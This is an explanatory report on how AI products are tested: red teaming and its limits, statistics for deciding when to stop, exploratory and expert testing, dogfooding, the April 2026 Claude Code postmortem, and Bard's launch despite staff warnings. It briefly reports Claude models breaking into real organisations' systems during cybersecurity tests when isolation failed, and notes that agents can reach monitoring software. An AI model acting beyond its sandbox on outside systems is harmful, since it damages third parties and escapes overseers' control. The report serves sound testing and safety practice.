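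Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, found a smaller gap between automated and manual attacks. Their company, Dreadnode, runs a website of puzzles in which players attack language models, and they analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 players. Players who used automation on a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. But the players chose their own methods, and people who can program an attack are probably better attackers to begin with. More than half of the "automated" cases also included work by hand. On some puzzles that called for creative reasoning, the manual players who succeeded were about five times as fast as those who used automation.

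Such comparisons are hard to make fair. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that contest entrants range from experts to novices, so an average human score can understate what a skilled person would achieve. Programs also often make orders of magnitude more attempts than people. A more basic limitation is that in both studies someone had set the goal in advance. The results show that programs are good at reaching a known target, but not whether they can notice a harm that nobody has listed.

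The evidence on that second skill consists of cases, and most of them favour people. Human testers found the imitated voices and the gap in DALL-E 2's filters. Programs can also find new ways to reach an assigned goal. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of prompt injection that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. OpenAI says it will keep using human and third-party red teams alongside the program. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) supports combining human and automated methods. Its system succeeded in 75% of attacks using only methods devised by people, 78% using only its own, and more than 80% using both.

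People also have to check what the programs report. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) describes one automated run in which only five of 26 findings were real attacks, all of the same type. Three shorter runs of a simpler attacker gave only seven findings, but three were real and covered two types, so a longer list of findings doesn't mean wider coverage. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' experience, model graders work well for spotting explicit sexual content but are less reliable in medicine or cybersecurity.

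Tests of models that can act on their own may also do damage outside the test. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic believes that properly isolated environments would have prevented the incidents. Prompts can't enforce isolation, so testers have to block outside connections in the network itself, confirm before each run that the block works, and monitor the run so they can stop it if a model reaches outside systems.

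### Is it security theatre?

A successful attack shows that a failure can happen, but not how often it will. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that after finding a prompt that produces harmful content, they may not know how likely it is to do so again, why it worked, or which other prompts would work. Feffer and colleagues reviewed six publicly reported exercises, on models including GPT-4 and two versions of Claude, and found that goals were often vague and that no standard governed what companies disclosed. Only half of the exercises led to the publication of specific examples of harmful behaviour. All six found problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

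The finding about releases is weaker than it looks because the reviewers relied on public reports and news stories, and a company that quietly abandons a model has little reason to publish a report on how it was attacked. Developers also responded with repairs, which may well have been the right decision. The stronger criticism is that companies gave so few details that the reviewers often couldn't tell whether the repairs had worked.

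Companies increasingly report red teaming results as numbers, usually the attack success rate, the share of attacks that work. This rate does not measure how often failures occur in ordinary use. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable things and each is a valid measurement. Published comparisons often fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

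Attack success rates can depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. Two products tested with the same ten attack prompts could both have a single-attempt success rate of 10%. On product A, one prompt always works and the other nine never do. On product B, each prompt works one time in ten. If the attacker can try each prompt 15 times, product A's rate stays at 10% but product B's rises to 79% (1 − 0.9^15 ≈ 0.79). Gray Swan's 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra allows 15 attempts, so it isn't comparable to another company's single-attempt rate.

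Test results depend just as much on the choice of attacks. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of prompts that attacker programs had written to defeat earlier models. As OpenAI acknowledges, this made the earlier models do worse, so part of Astra's apparent improvement comes from how the set was built. To check that Astra hadn't merely learned to resist familiar attackers, OpenAI took half the prompts from a program whose attacks it had kept out of training. The system card also warns that results on deliberately difficult prompts don't represent ordinary traffic.

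Defenders of red teaming reply that it was never meant to estimate how often failures occur. Microsoft calls it a first step in identifying potential harms, followed by work to measure and manage the risks. A company can estimate how common a failure is in other ways, such as replaying past conversations with the new model. It can also turn red teamers' findings into a test suite. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI started from red teamers' prompts, had GPT-4 write many more like them, and used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the product refused or safely rewrote forbidden requests.

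For the most serious harms, one reproducible case may justify action, however rarely it occurs. Feffer and colleagues themselves report that every red teaming exercise they reviewed revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Their objection therefore applies to companies that cite red teaming as proof of safety, but it is not a reason to stop red teaming.

A company has good reason to keep working attacks secret, but it could list the areas it tested and those it knowingly left out, and say how long the work took and what it cost. Feffer and colleagues consider the cost relatively safe to disclose, yet none of the six exercises came with a complete figure.

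### Deciding when to stop

A red team can nearly always find one more failure, so it needs a way to judge whether the search is still worthwhile. Statisticians faced the same problem when counting animal species, where a few are common and many are rare. Suppose a team has filed 200 reports and sorted them by type of failure, and 30 types appear exactly once and 10 appear twice.

I. J. Good published the first useful estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If n is the number of reports and f₁ the number of types seen once, the chance that the next report will be of a new type is about

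f₁ / n = 30 / 200 = 15%

If a randomly chosen report from the 200 had arrived last, its type would have been new only if no other report shared it. That is true of 30 reports, so the estimated chance that the next report will be of a new type is 15%. With so few reports the estimate is rough, and its 95% interval runs from about 8% to 22%.

A second estimate, by the statistician Anne Chao, gives a minimum for the number of types nobody has seen yet. With f₂ for the types seen twice, it is

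f₀ ≥ f₁² / (2f₂) = 30² / (2 × 10) = 45

Suppose failure type i turns up λᵢ times on average in a campaign of this size, and the counts follow the Poisson distribution. The expected numbers of types seen zero times, once and twice are then Σe^(−λᵢ), Σλᵢe^(−λᵢ) and ½Σλᵢ²e^(−λᵢ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the first sum is at least the square of the second divided by twice the third, which gives the formula. The expected number of unseen types equals this minimum if all types are equally common, and exceeds it if some are much rarer than others, as is likely.

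At least 45 unseen failure types would share about 15% of future reports, so on average each would account for no more than one report in 300. Another 20 reports should reveal about three new types, which the company can weigh against the cost of collecting those reports. It might stop when the estimated share of future reports describing unseen types falls below 2%. It should count severe failures separately and apply a stricter limit to them, because the overall figure counts a clumsy phrase the same as a dangerous instruction.

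Both estimates assume that the reports are independent random draws from one fixed population, but red teaming reports are not. Testers often try variations of an attack that has succeeded. Feffer and colleagues found that some testers under time pressure kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. A few testers can also account for a large share of the attempts. On Dreadnode's website, one player made 37,698 attempts, nearly 18% of the total, while the median player made 18. The product also changes as developers repair it during the campaign.

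These habits can push the estimates in either direction. If the next 200 reports are all variations on one well-known attack, the estimated chance of a new type falls from 15% to 7.5%, even though nobody has explored anything new. The estimate of unseen types stays at 45 because the numbers of types seen once and twice haven't changed. A contest that pays only for the first report of each failure raises the estimates, since players have no reason to send in duplicates and more types are seen only once. Sorting failures into finer categories also raises both estimates.

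Even if the reports were perfectly random, the estimate would only predict what the same testers will find next, which may be very different from what users will encounter. A high estimate is still a good reason to continue, but a low one may only mean that these testers have run out of ideas. Before stopping, the company should bring in different people or another attack program and see whether new types appear again.

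## Hands-on testing by experts and dedicated quality-assurance staff

Hands-on testers use the product much as a customer would and look for anything that seems wrong, whereas red teamers usually try to cause a particular harm. Hands-on testers might notice that a chatbot's tone has become condescending, or that its replies no longer reflect what the user said half an hour earlier.

Human testers are slower than an automated test suite, but they can recognise faults that its criteria don't cover. If five testers hold 60 conversations in total before a release, they have only a 45% chance of encountering a fault that occurs in one conversation out of 100. But if a fault in tone affects a third of all replies, they will notice it within an hour, while a suite of 10,000 prompts will miss it if none of its criteria covers tone.

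### An exploratory session

In scripted testing, the tester works from steps and an expected result written beforehand. Exploratory testing has no such script. Itkonen and Mäntylä (2013), in *Are Test Cases Needed?*, quote a standard definition, "simultaneous learning, test design, and test execution." What the product has just done helps the tester decide what to try next. The testing blog DevelopSense treats the two approaches as ends of a continuum, so a session can fall anywhere between them.

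Experienced testers have hunches about where products break. With a chatbot, they may "correct" a right answer to see whether the model gives in, or mention an important fact once and wait to see if it survives a long conversation. To keep track of such work, managers can use session-based test management, a method that Jonathan Bach published in 2000. The tester works for a fixed time on a written mission, which testers call a charter, and keeps notes. Here is a charter for an imaginary chatbot that plans family meals:

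| Item | Charter |
|---|---|
| Mission | Find out whether the chatbot still respects what a parent has said about the family after a long conversation |
| Product | Candidate 14, default settings, memory off |
| Time | 90 minutes, one tester |
| Start with | Mention a daughter's sesame allergy once, then plan a week of dinners |
| Vary | Change the subject and return; ask for substitutes; sound rushed |
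| Watch for | Unsafe ingredients, forgotten facts, lecturing |
| Leave out | Shopping lists, which another tester is covering |

The session might lead to this bug report:

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Title | Suggests tahini dressing after the user has reported a sesame allergy |
| Product | Candidate 14, default settings, memory off |
| Steps | State the allergy in the second message. Plan five dinners over about 40 messages. Ask for a quick salad dressing. |
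| Result | Recommends tahini, which is made from sesame, with no warning |
| Expected | Avoids sesame, or asks whether the daughter will eat the salad |
| Frequency | 4 of 10 tries in the long conversation; 0 of 10 in a five-message one |
| Severity | High, because a parent who trusts the answer could give the child an allergen |
| Cause | Unknown; possibly the length of the conversation |
| Also noticed | When corrected, apologises for three paragraphs before giving a new recipe |

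The tester saved the long conversation and sent its last message ten times, which is quicker than repeating 40 messages. Ten tries leave a lot of doubt about the failure rate, with a 95% interval from about 12% to 74%. If conversation length made no difference, a split as uneven as four failures against none would still occur by chance about 9% of the time. The tester therefore left the cause open in the report, and somebody with an automated test can run the two conversations a few hundred times. The tester also reported the long apology, which was not on the list of things to watch for.

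### Exploring compared with following a script

Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues (2014), in *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing*, gave 24 practitioners and 46 students 90 minutes to test a text editor. Half did exploratory testing, and the other half worked from test cases. The exploratory testers found 292 defects, and the scripted testers found 62. The exploratory testers also found more of the severe or critical defects (131 against 16) and more of the defects that were hardest to detect (30 against 2). The scripted testers filed more false reports (44 against 27), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

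Much of the large gap arose because both groups had the same total time, and the scripted testers had to write their test cases within it. Itkonen and Mäntylä counted preparation separately in an experiment with 51 students and found no difference in the number of defects detected. Exploratory testing still took less work overall and produced fewer false reports. The two experiments suggest that writing a script takes time testers could spend looking for defects, but using one doesn't stop them from noticing defects.

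Writing a script can be worth the effort if the company runs it on many versions. For a generative AI product, though, a program can usually do the repeated runs, which leaves human testers free to explore. Neither experiment provides much evidence about judging tone, because a text editor's commands have far clearer right results than a chatbot's replies.

In exploratory testing, it is hard to know how much of the product testers have covered or to repeat a session exactly, and the results depend heavily on who is testing. The students in Itkonen and Mäntylä's experiment had trouble recording what they had tried. Charters and saved conversations help with tracking coverage and repeating sessions, but they don't make up for a tester's lack of skill.

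### Who does the testing

Some AI companies employ specialists in model behavior. At OpenAI, experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well spend a lot of time using each new model before launch. They judge whether its answers feel helpful and respectful and fit the values in the Model Spec. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks" and accepts that they involve taste. In April 2025, before OpenAI released the sycophantic ChatGPT update, some of these testers felt that it was "slightly off".

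Evaluation engineers turn such impressions into tests that a program can repeat. At Microsoft, data scientists often do this work. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024) found that about a third of the people surveyed there had involved data scientists in writing tests. One interviewee said that software engineers tend to expect every test to pass, but 63 failures on a benchmark may just show the system's limits.

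Subject experts can spot errors that sound plausible to everyone else. Lawyers check a legal product's answers, and a clinical product needs clinicians. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed a retail team that began with interviews and workshops, then built a platform where interior designers scored the product's accuracy. Experts are most useful when the team keeps going back to them, because they can explain why an answer is wrong, not just mark it. But they are expensive, and several interviewees had trouble recruiting them.

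Companies use contractors to get human judgement on a larger scale. According to a Guardian report quoted in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing* (2025), Google gets many of its raters through a firm called GlobalLogic, which divides them into generalists and "super raters". The super rater group started in 2023 with 25 people. Workers said most of the early hires were teachers, and others included writers and physics PhDs. Raters score, rewrite and test answers from Google's Gemini chatbot and from AI Overviews, its search summaries.

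More than 200 of these contract workers lost their jobs without warning in August 2025, according to Goreja (2025), citing WIRED. Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors* adds that super raters needed a master's degree or doctorate, and that Google was reportedly developing a model to do the rating. Some workers feared they were training their own replacement. Others believed they had lost their jobs for complaining about pay, and two filed complaints with the US National Labor Relations Board.

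Google told the Guardian that ratings are one of many measurements it combines to assess how well its systems are working, and that they do not directly affect its models. But replacing the raters with other people or a model can shift the scores, just as changing a criterion can. A company can check for this by having the old and new raters score the same answers before the changeover, which is impossible if the old raters leave without notice. As with red teamers, it also has to limit how much disturbing output any one rater reads.

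### Do dedicated testers find more?

The best evidence comes from ordinary software. Mäntylä, Itkonen and Iivonen (2012), in *Who Tested My Software?*, examined the defect databases of three medium-sized companies that made software for engineers. People in every kind of job reported defects, including sales staff and managers. Only one company employed its own specialist testers. A second had hired two outside testing consultants for a few months, and the third had decided against specialists because it valued knowledge of its customers' work more.

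At the company with its own testers, the typical tester reported more defects than the typical member of any other group. But the company fixed only 58% of the testers' reports, compared with 78% of those from developers. At the company that used consultants, the corresponding figures were 36% and 57%. Managers said that specialists find many defects, but not always ones that matter to users.

A low fix rate doesn't prove that reports were unimportant. Developers often repair problems they reported themselves. At the two companies where Mäntylä and colleagues could check, they had done so for 25% and 21% of developers' reports. The consultants had also left about eight months before the researchers collected the data, so they were no longer there to press for repairs. The databases didn't record how long anyone spent testing, so nobody can tell who found more per hour.

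The finding most likely to carry over to AI products is the value of knowing the customer. Two of the companies noticed that sales and consulting staff found many defects while preparing demonstrations, because they were trying to do what a customer would do. One company responded by having an internal customer demonstrate each new version to the developers, which made it harder for the developers to bypass problems. Having a lawyer use a legal chatbot to prepare a real piece of work could bring the same benefit.

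The developers' advantage probably carries over less well to generative AI products. A developer who finds a crash in their own code can often fix it quickly. Someone building on another company's model can't retrain it, and may not know whether the prompt or the model caused the problem.

### A stopgap or a lasting need?

Hands-on testing is common even in companies with plenty of tools. Nahar and colleagues interviewed 26 people at Microsoft and emailed a survey to 12,878 more. They received 332 responses, of which 182 concerned language-model features. Of the people who answered, 76.6% reported manual testing as a burden, and 36.3% reported that their evaluation mechanisms were missing or inconsistent. Van der Maden and colleagues misread both figures, citing 76.6% as the share of effort that teams spend on manual testing and 36.3% as the share of teams with proper mechanisms. The survey's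 response rate was below 3%, so even the correct figures may not represent Microsoft as a whole.

Van der Maden and colleagues' own study looked at a wider range of employers, from firms with fewer than five people to very large ones. Between February and May 2025 they spent 45 to 60 minutes with each of their 19 interviewees, and they sorted what they heard into ten practices:

| Practice | Practitioners, out of 19 |
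|---|---|
| Collecting feedback from users | 17 |
| Working with subject experts | 15 |
| Working out which qualities to judge | 14 |
| Choosing practical measures | 14 |
| Running automated tests | 13 |
| Agreeing across teams on what to evaluate | 13 |
| Informal "vibe checks" | 12 |
| Turning improvised methods into reusable ones | 11 |
| Arguing for time and money to evaluate | 10 |
| Documenting and sharing methods | 6 |

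Van der Maden and colleagues argue that much of the heavy manual testing of generative AI products is a necessary adaptation to the way these products work, whereas earlier research mostly treats it as a burden that better metrics will remove. They give four reasons. A general-purpose model's score on a public test is weak evidence of how well it will work for one particular use. Users can reasonably disagree about what a good answer is. Familiar metrics often fail to track what users experience. And new evaluation frameworks can take more time to learn than they seem to be worth.

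The argument is convincing for the early stage of testing, when the team doesn't yet know what to measure and so can't rely on a metric. One data scientist, for example, first tried prompts by hand to decide what to look for, then generated many more answers with different models and settings and put them in a spreadsheet for users to rate.

The case for people continuing to do the judging afterwards is weaker. Frameworks may become easier to learn, and model graders have improved since the interviews in early 2025. Practitioners may also have relied on manual testing only because their tools were poor. The researchers acknowledge that they relied on self-reports and that their background in human-computer interaction shaped their interpretation. Only three of the 12 people who described vibe checks could explain with any clarity what they did in one, which makes the practice hard to replace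 but also hard to evaluate. Disagreement between users is the reason to keep human judges that is most likely to last, since better graders won't make everyone want the same answer.

### Making judgement easier to check and share

Critics object that expert judgement is subjective and too slow for a product with millions of users. An engineer told van der Maden and colleagues that "humans don't scale". Testers can answer part of this objection by recording their judgements in a form that others can use.

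The designer of a creative writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for several fictional characters, read the results aloud and asked whether each sounded like a real person. The designer marked every result in a large spreadsheet. The marks still depended on taste, but they made it possible to compare prompts and return to the results later. A researcher on an educational product kept a list of what made answers feel good or bad, then gave it to a model as grading criteria. The model was most useful when it pointed to specific strong and weak passages, and the researcher made the final decision.

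A review of experiments cited by Itkonen and Mäntylä found that combining testers reveals more faults than combining techniques. If three testers each have an independent 40% chance of noticing a fault, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. The real figure will often be lower because people with similar backgrounds tend to miss the same faults.

Several testers can also show how far a judgement is shared. Two of them grade the same answers separately, and the team calculates Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

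κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers the two testers agree on, and pₑ is the share they would agree on by chance. If each tester passes 90% of answers, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% by chance, so actual agreement of 88% gives a κ of only 0.33. The testers should then go through the answers they disagreed on. Sometimes the criterion is vague and needs rewriting. On tone, both testers may be right, but about different users.

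Severity needs the same treatment, because people tend to overrate the faults that affect their own work. Mäntylä and colleagues saw this at two of the three companies they studied. The third decided how important each defect was in a weekly meeting, which seems to have prevented the problem.

Written criteria let a company apply an expert's judgement to far more answers than the expert could read. Some Microsoft teams have a model grade the answers first and then have people check the grades, partly because the teams found model graders inconsistent. Nahar and colleagues also saw teams using model graders to check the syntax of generated code, which an ordinary program can do more reliably.

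A written criterion can leave out what the expert noticed. One of van der Maden's interviewees called a meeting to agree on what to evaluate and discovered that the designers and the AI engineers had been talking about different things. They settled on "groundedness", meaning whether an answer is based on the customer's documents, largely because people objected to it least, although a well-grounded answer can still be condescending. The Google team behind NotebookLM, which turns documents into AI-generated podcasts, wanted to know whether the podcasts were entertaining and found both yes-or-no ratings and numerical scales inadequate. For qualities like these, testers should be able to file a bug report when something feels wrong, even if they can't explain why, and attach the conversation so that other testers can try to identify the problem.

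## Dogfooding: employees as the first users

Dogfooding tests a product on employees' real work, which puts it into situations that nobody designed. A company has far more employees than testers, and many of them have work for the product to do. Programmers can give a new coding agent the bugs they would otherwise fix themselves, and lawyers can try a chatbot on the contracts they have to read that week.

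### Release rings

Companies usually release a new version in stages called rings. The first ring is normally the team that builds the product, followed by volunteers from other teams, the whole company, and then outsiders. A version moves to the next ring once its current users stop reporting serious faults. Google released Bard, its first chatbot, this way in 2023. About 80,000 employees and 10,000 invited "trusted testers" tried it before Google opened a waiting list to people in the US and UK, according to *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes* (Prakash, 2023).

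Small early rings limit the damage from a faulty build. If a build deletes files, it is better for the losses to fall on a dozen engineers who know how to recover them. Small rings also leave more employees who have not yet tried the product and can give first impressions later. Someone who has used a product for a month can no longer say how confusing it is on the first day.

Employees often give feedback in message channels, where they write whatever comes to mind. In October 2026, Google employees were trying a version of the Gemini 4 model codenamed Carbon on Jetski, an internal coding platform. *编程体验接近Opus 5.5？* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's reporting, quotes some of their messages. One called Carbon really good, and others compared it to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, though one of them added that it needed more testing. Comments like these help a team choose between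 versions, but they don't identify anything to fix. Codenames can also cause confusion, since the model that Google released as Gemini 4 Argon was called Barium-B internally. A useful report therefore gives the exact build and any experiments running on the employee's account.

Most people don't stop work to write a report, so companies also keep usage logs. An employee who interrupts the agent, undoes its edits or asks for the same thing three times has left evidence of a fault without reporting it. Someone then has to merge duplicate reports, try to reproduce each fault, judge how serious it is and find a person to fix it. Reproducing a fault is often the hardest part, because an agent's mistake may depend on hundreds of files and hours of earlier work. The repaired build goes back to the first ring.

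### What long, real work reveals

Employees' work is longer and less self-contained than most tasks in a test suite, which a program has to be able to set up and grade. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can inspect files, run commands and use other software on a person's behalf. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026), OpenAI's study of its own usage data, reports that on one day in June 2026 the median OpenAI employee using Codex had it working for 2.5 hours. In one week, 28.6% of the employees using it ran five or more agents at the same time at least once.

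Work on this scale exposes faults that a five-minute task can't. An agent may forget a decision it made hours earlier or undo its own fix, and two agents may edit the same file. Red teams are also unlikely to find these faults, because they look for successful attacks rather than an agent that starts forgetting things in its third hour of work.

Employees also know what they wanted. A programmer who has maintained a piece of software for years can tell that a change is clumsy even if it passes every test, so the company doesn't need to write a criterion for that task first. The reports about Gemini 4 may be an example. 鲍's *追求“跑分”但“实测”平平，谷歌“新旗舰”Gemini 4被内部员工质疑* summarises a Bloomberg article in which people familiar with the model said it scored well on benchmarks but did less well on employees' own coding. One of them singled out front-end design (how an app or website looks and responds),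 which is hard for a program to grade. Google called the criticism inaccurate. Other employees thought the model had caught up with its rivals, and one denied that it struggled with real coding tasks. Anonymous accounts from a handful of people can't show how common the problem was, and Google would need its own logs and reports to find that out.

Staff use also adds volume. If 2,000 employees each run five sessions a day, a fault that affects one session in 1,000 will appear about ten times daily, whereas a suite of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of missing it. But the fault will reach ten different people, each of whom may blame their own instructions, so it becomes visible only when somebody connects their reports.

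### The Claude Code postmortem of April 2026

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

| Change | In effect | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits | Users found the agent less intelligent |
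| Old reasoning cleared after an idle hour | March 26 to April 10 | Cheaper, faster return to an old session | A bug cleared it on every later turn |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Less verbose answers | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it answers. On the high setting, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the interface appeared frozen. Anthropic's tests showed that medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less intelligent, so the company considered the loss worth accepting and made medium the default. Many users disagreed, and Anthropic tried making the setting easier to find. Most people still stayed on the default, and after more complaints the company restored the higher one.

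The second change went wrong because of a programming error. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so that on later turns the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic's servers also keep a temporary copy, or cache, of recent input, which makes the next request cheaper but expires after a period without activity. Anthropic reasoned that a session idle for over an hour would have to be processed afresh anyway, so this was a good time to remove the old reasoning and send less text.

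The code was supposed to remove old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Instead, it kept removing reasoning on every turn until the session ended, leaving only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, that counted as a new turn, so the code also removed the reasoning behind the current step. The agent kept working with less and less record of what it was trying to do, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The shortened requests also failed to match the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some customers used up their allowances unusually fast.

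Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and dogfooding all missed the bug. Staff could encounter it only after resuming an idle session, and two unrelated changes made it hard to reproduce. One was a server-side message-queuing experiment that Anthropic ran only for internal users. The other changed how the product displayed the model's thinking, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. This second change was also in the public build, so Anthropic missed the bug even when testing that build. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

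Employees can miss such a fault when other changes hide it in most sessions. As an invented example, suppose they run 10,000 sessions a day and leave 5% of them, or 500, idle for over an hour. If other changes suppress the bug in 95% of those idle sessions, it appears in only 25, spread across the company. Few of the people who see it would suspect the cache, because a forgetful agent looks much like a model that happens to be performing poorly.

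The third change, a new line in the system prompt, was meant to correct Claude Opus 4.7's tendency to write too much. It limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic tested the change internally for several weeks, saw no regression in the evaluations it ran, and released it with the new model. During the later investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

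Staff could hardly have noticed a loss that small. If it meant three more failures per 100 tasks, someone who gives the agent ten tasks a day would see one extra failure about every three days. A test suite is the right tool for finding a fault like this, provided it covers the affected skill and has enough tasks to detect a small drop.

Because the three changes reached different users at different times, they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it had trouble distinguishing the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and neither staff use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. It credits users who sent reports or posted reproducible examples with making the repairs possible. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* also describes Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 saved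 sessions, which found that the agent had moved from studying code first to editing it first. A company can run the same kind of analysis on its employees' sessions without waiting for complaints.

In response, Anthropic promised that a larger share of its staff would use the exact public build of Claude Code instead of the version for testing new features. It would also run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and gradually release any change that might make the agent less intelligent, leaving time to watch for problems. Anthropic also improved its automated code review after finding that Opus 4.7 could detect the caching bug when given all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 could not.

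InfoQ lists different internal builds among the reasons why staff use and testing caught none of the three faults. According to Anthropic, the lower reasoning effort was a misjudgement of what users wanted, and the length limits got through because the evaluations were too narrow. Only the caching bug was missed for a reason specific to staff, an experiment on the servers that could apply to an employee's account whichever build they installed. To see what customers see, some employees need ordinary accounts as well as the public build, with default settings and no internal experiments.

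They may need ordinary usage limits too. OpenAI doesn't restrict how much its employees can use its products. If Anthropic doesn't either, its staff couldn't have noticed the caching bug's second symptom, because they had no allowance to run out of.

### How employees differ from users

Even with the same software, employees use it differently. A widely repeated comparison holds that 97.9% of OpenAI's staff use Codex, against 0.7% of individual outside users. Johnston and colleagues describe the gap in similar terms, as "almost all" employees against fewer than 1% of individual users. These are shares of everyone who had recently used either ChatGPT or Codex, so the outside group consists mostly of people who only chat. Comparisons among people who do use Codex are more relevant to testing, and the last two rows of this table give them:

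| June 2026 | OpenAI staff | Business customers | Individual users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex at all | almost all | 17.3% | under 1% |
| Codex's share of the text generated in both products | 99.8% | 63.3% | 16.5% |
| Codex users who used a "skill" that week | 96.2% | 30.4% | 25.7% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 10.7% | 67.4% | 63.9% |

A skill is a saved set of instructions for a kind of task, which colleagues can share. Nearly every OpenAI employee who uses Codex relies on skills, but only about a quarter of individual users do. This matters for testing because a good skill can make up for a weakness in the product. If a colleague's instructions already tell the agent to check a spreadsheet's column names before changing it, the employee may never find out that the agent doesn't do so unprompted, though most customers would.

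The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* points out that all the figures come from the company that sells the product, and says that the study doesn't address whether OpenAI encourages its staff to use Codex. However, Johnston and colleagues do mention training sessions, regular feedback and a broad internal effort to adopt the tool. They also say that OpenAI's employees are unusually familiar with advanced models and do not represent a typical organisation. This is important for testers because these employees can find faults in demanding work with many agents but are poor at showing what a beginner will misunderstand.

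Employees differ from other users in language, settings and knowledge of the product, as well as in skill. A company whose staff work in English may get thousands of reports without learning anything about its product in Bengali. More staff sessions don't help if the condition that triggers a fault never occurs in them. Employees also know what a feature is supposed to do, so they avoid requests they expect to fail. They can ask the engineer who built it, and they may have changed an awkward default months ago and forgotten about it. Asking some of them to reset their settings and work in another language they know will reveal some of these faults, but they will still know how the product works.

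The effect of loyalty is harder to predict. Employees may go easy on their colleagues' work, and like internal red teamers they have an interest in the launch. At Google, though, staff have been openly scornful of the company's own tools. 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* quotes a spokesperson saying that the company encourages engineers to "vigorously test and critique" them. Frequent use is a less reliable sign of approval among employees than among customers, who can leave a product they dislike. Employees often have no alternative, so those who dislike a product still appear in its usage logs. Slashdot's *Google's Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up On AI Coding*, quoting Bloomberg, reports that Google bars most of its staff from using rival coding tools unless they can make a business case.

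### Bard and the limits of a warning

Google employees who tested Bard in 2023 found serious faults, and the company launched the chatbot anyway. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report reprinted by Insurance Journal, draws on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former employees. One employee concluded that Bard was "a pathological liar". Another found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third found that its answers on scuba diving could get someone killed.

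In February 2023, a Google employee wrote in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people saw the message, and many of them agreed, saying that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong. The following month, according to Bloomberg's sources, Google's head of AI governance, Jen Gennai, overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her team had said that Bard wasn't ready. Google opened Bard to the public soon afterwards and called it an "experiment".

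Gennai disputed part of this account. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to a group of senior leaders, who decided that a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers was appropriate. There was a case for that decision, because the waiting list was in effect another ring, some employees thought Bard safer than competing chatbots, and others believed that public feedback would improve the technology faster.

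The exercise had still worked as a test, because staff had found the faults that mattered, described them plainly and told thousands of colleagues. But Google seems to have lacked a rule, agreed before the results came in, about which findings would delay the launch. The previous December, Gennai had told reviewers that a fairness score of 80 or 85% might be enough for a launch, where the company might otherwise have aimed for 99%. Without a fixed threshold, executives can treat a popular message asking for a delay as one more opinion to weigh against a competitor's head start.

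Employees also need a way to report bad news about a product. Bloomberg reported that Google had introduced community guidelines on the mailing lists and internal channels where staff used to voice their doubts. The stated aim was to reduce toxicity, but several employees saw the guidelines as an attempt to police what they said. A company can moderate its chat rooms without losing this information if it has a separate process for reporting product faults, in which someone must answer each serious report and record the decision.

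Internal results have delayed Google's releases since then. The Next Web's *Google’s next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule* reported in 2026 that a new model was late because its coding fell short of internal goals. According to 鲍, Google later abandoned the version it had planned to call Gemini 3.5 Pro. Neither account makes clear how much those goals reflected staff experience rather than benchmark scores.

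### Internal use is already a deployment

An agent can mislead the employees who try it, as early chatbots could, but it can also act on their computers with whatever access they give it. At an AI company, that may include customers' records, the product's source code, and the software that tests and monitors the agent, so a mistake can do harm long before public release. Google restricted rival coding tools, reportedly for security reasons, and an unreleased agent of its own raises some of the same concerns.

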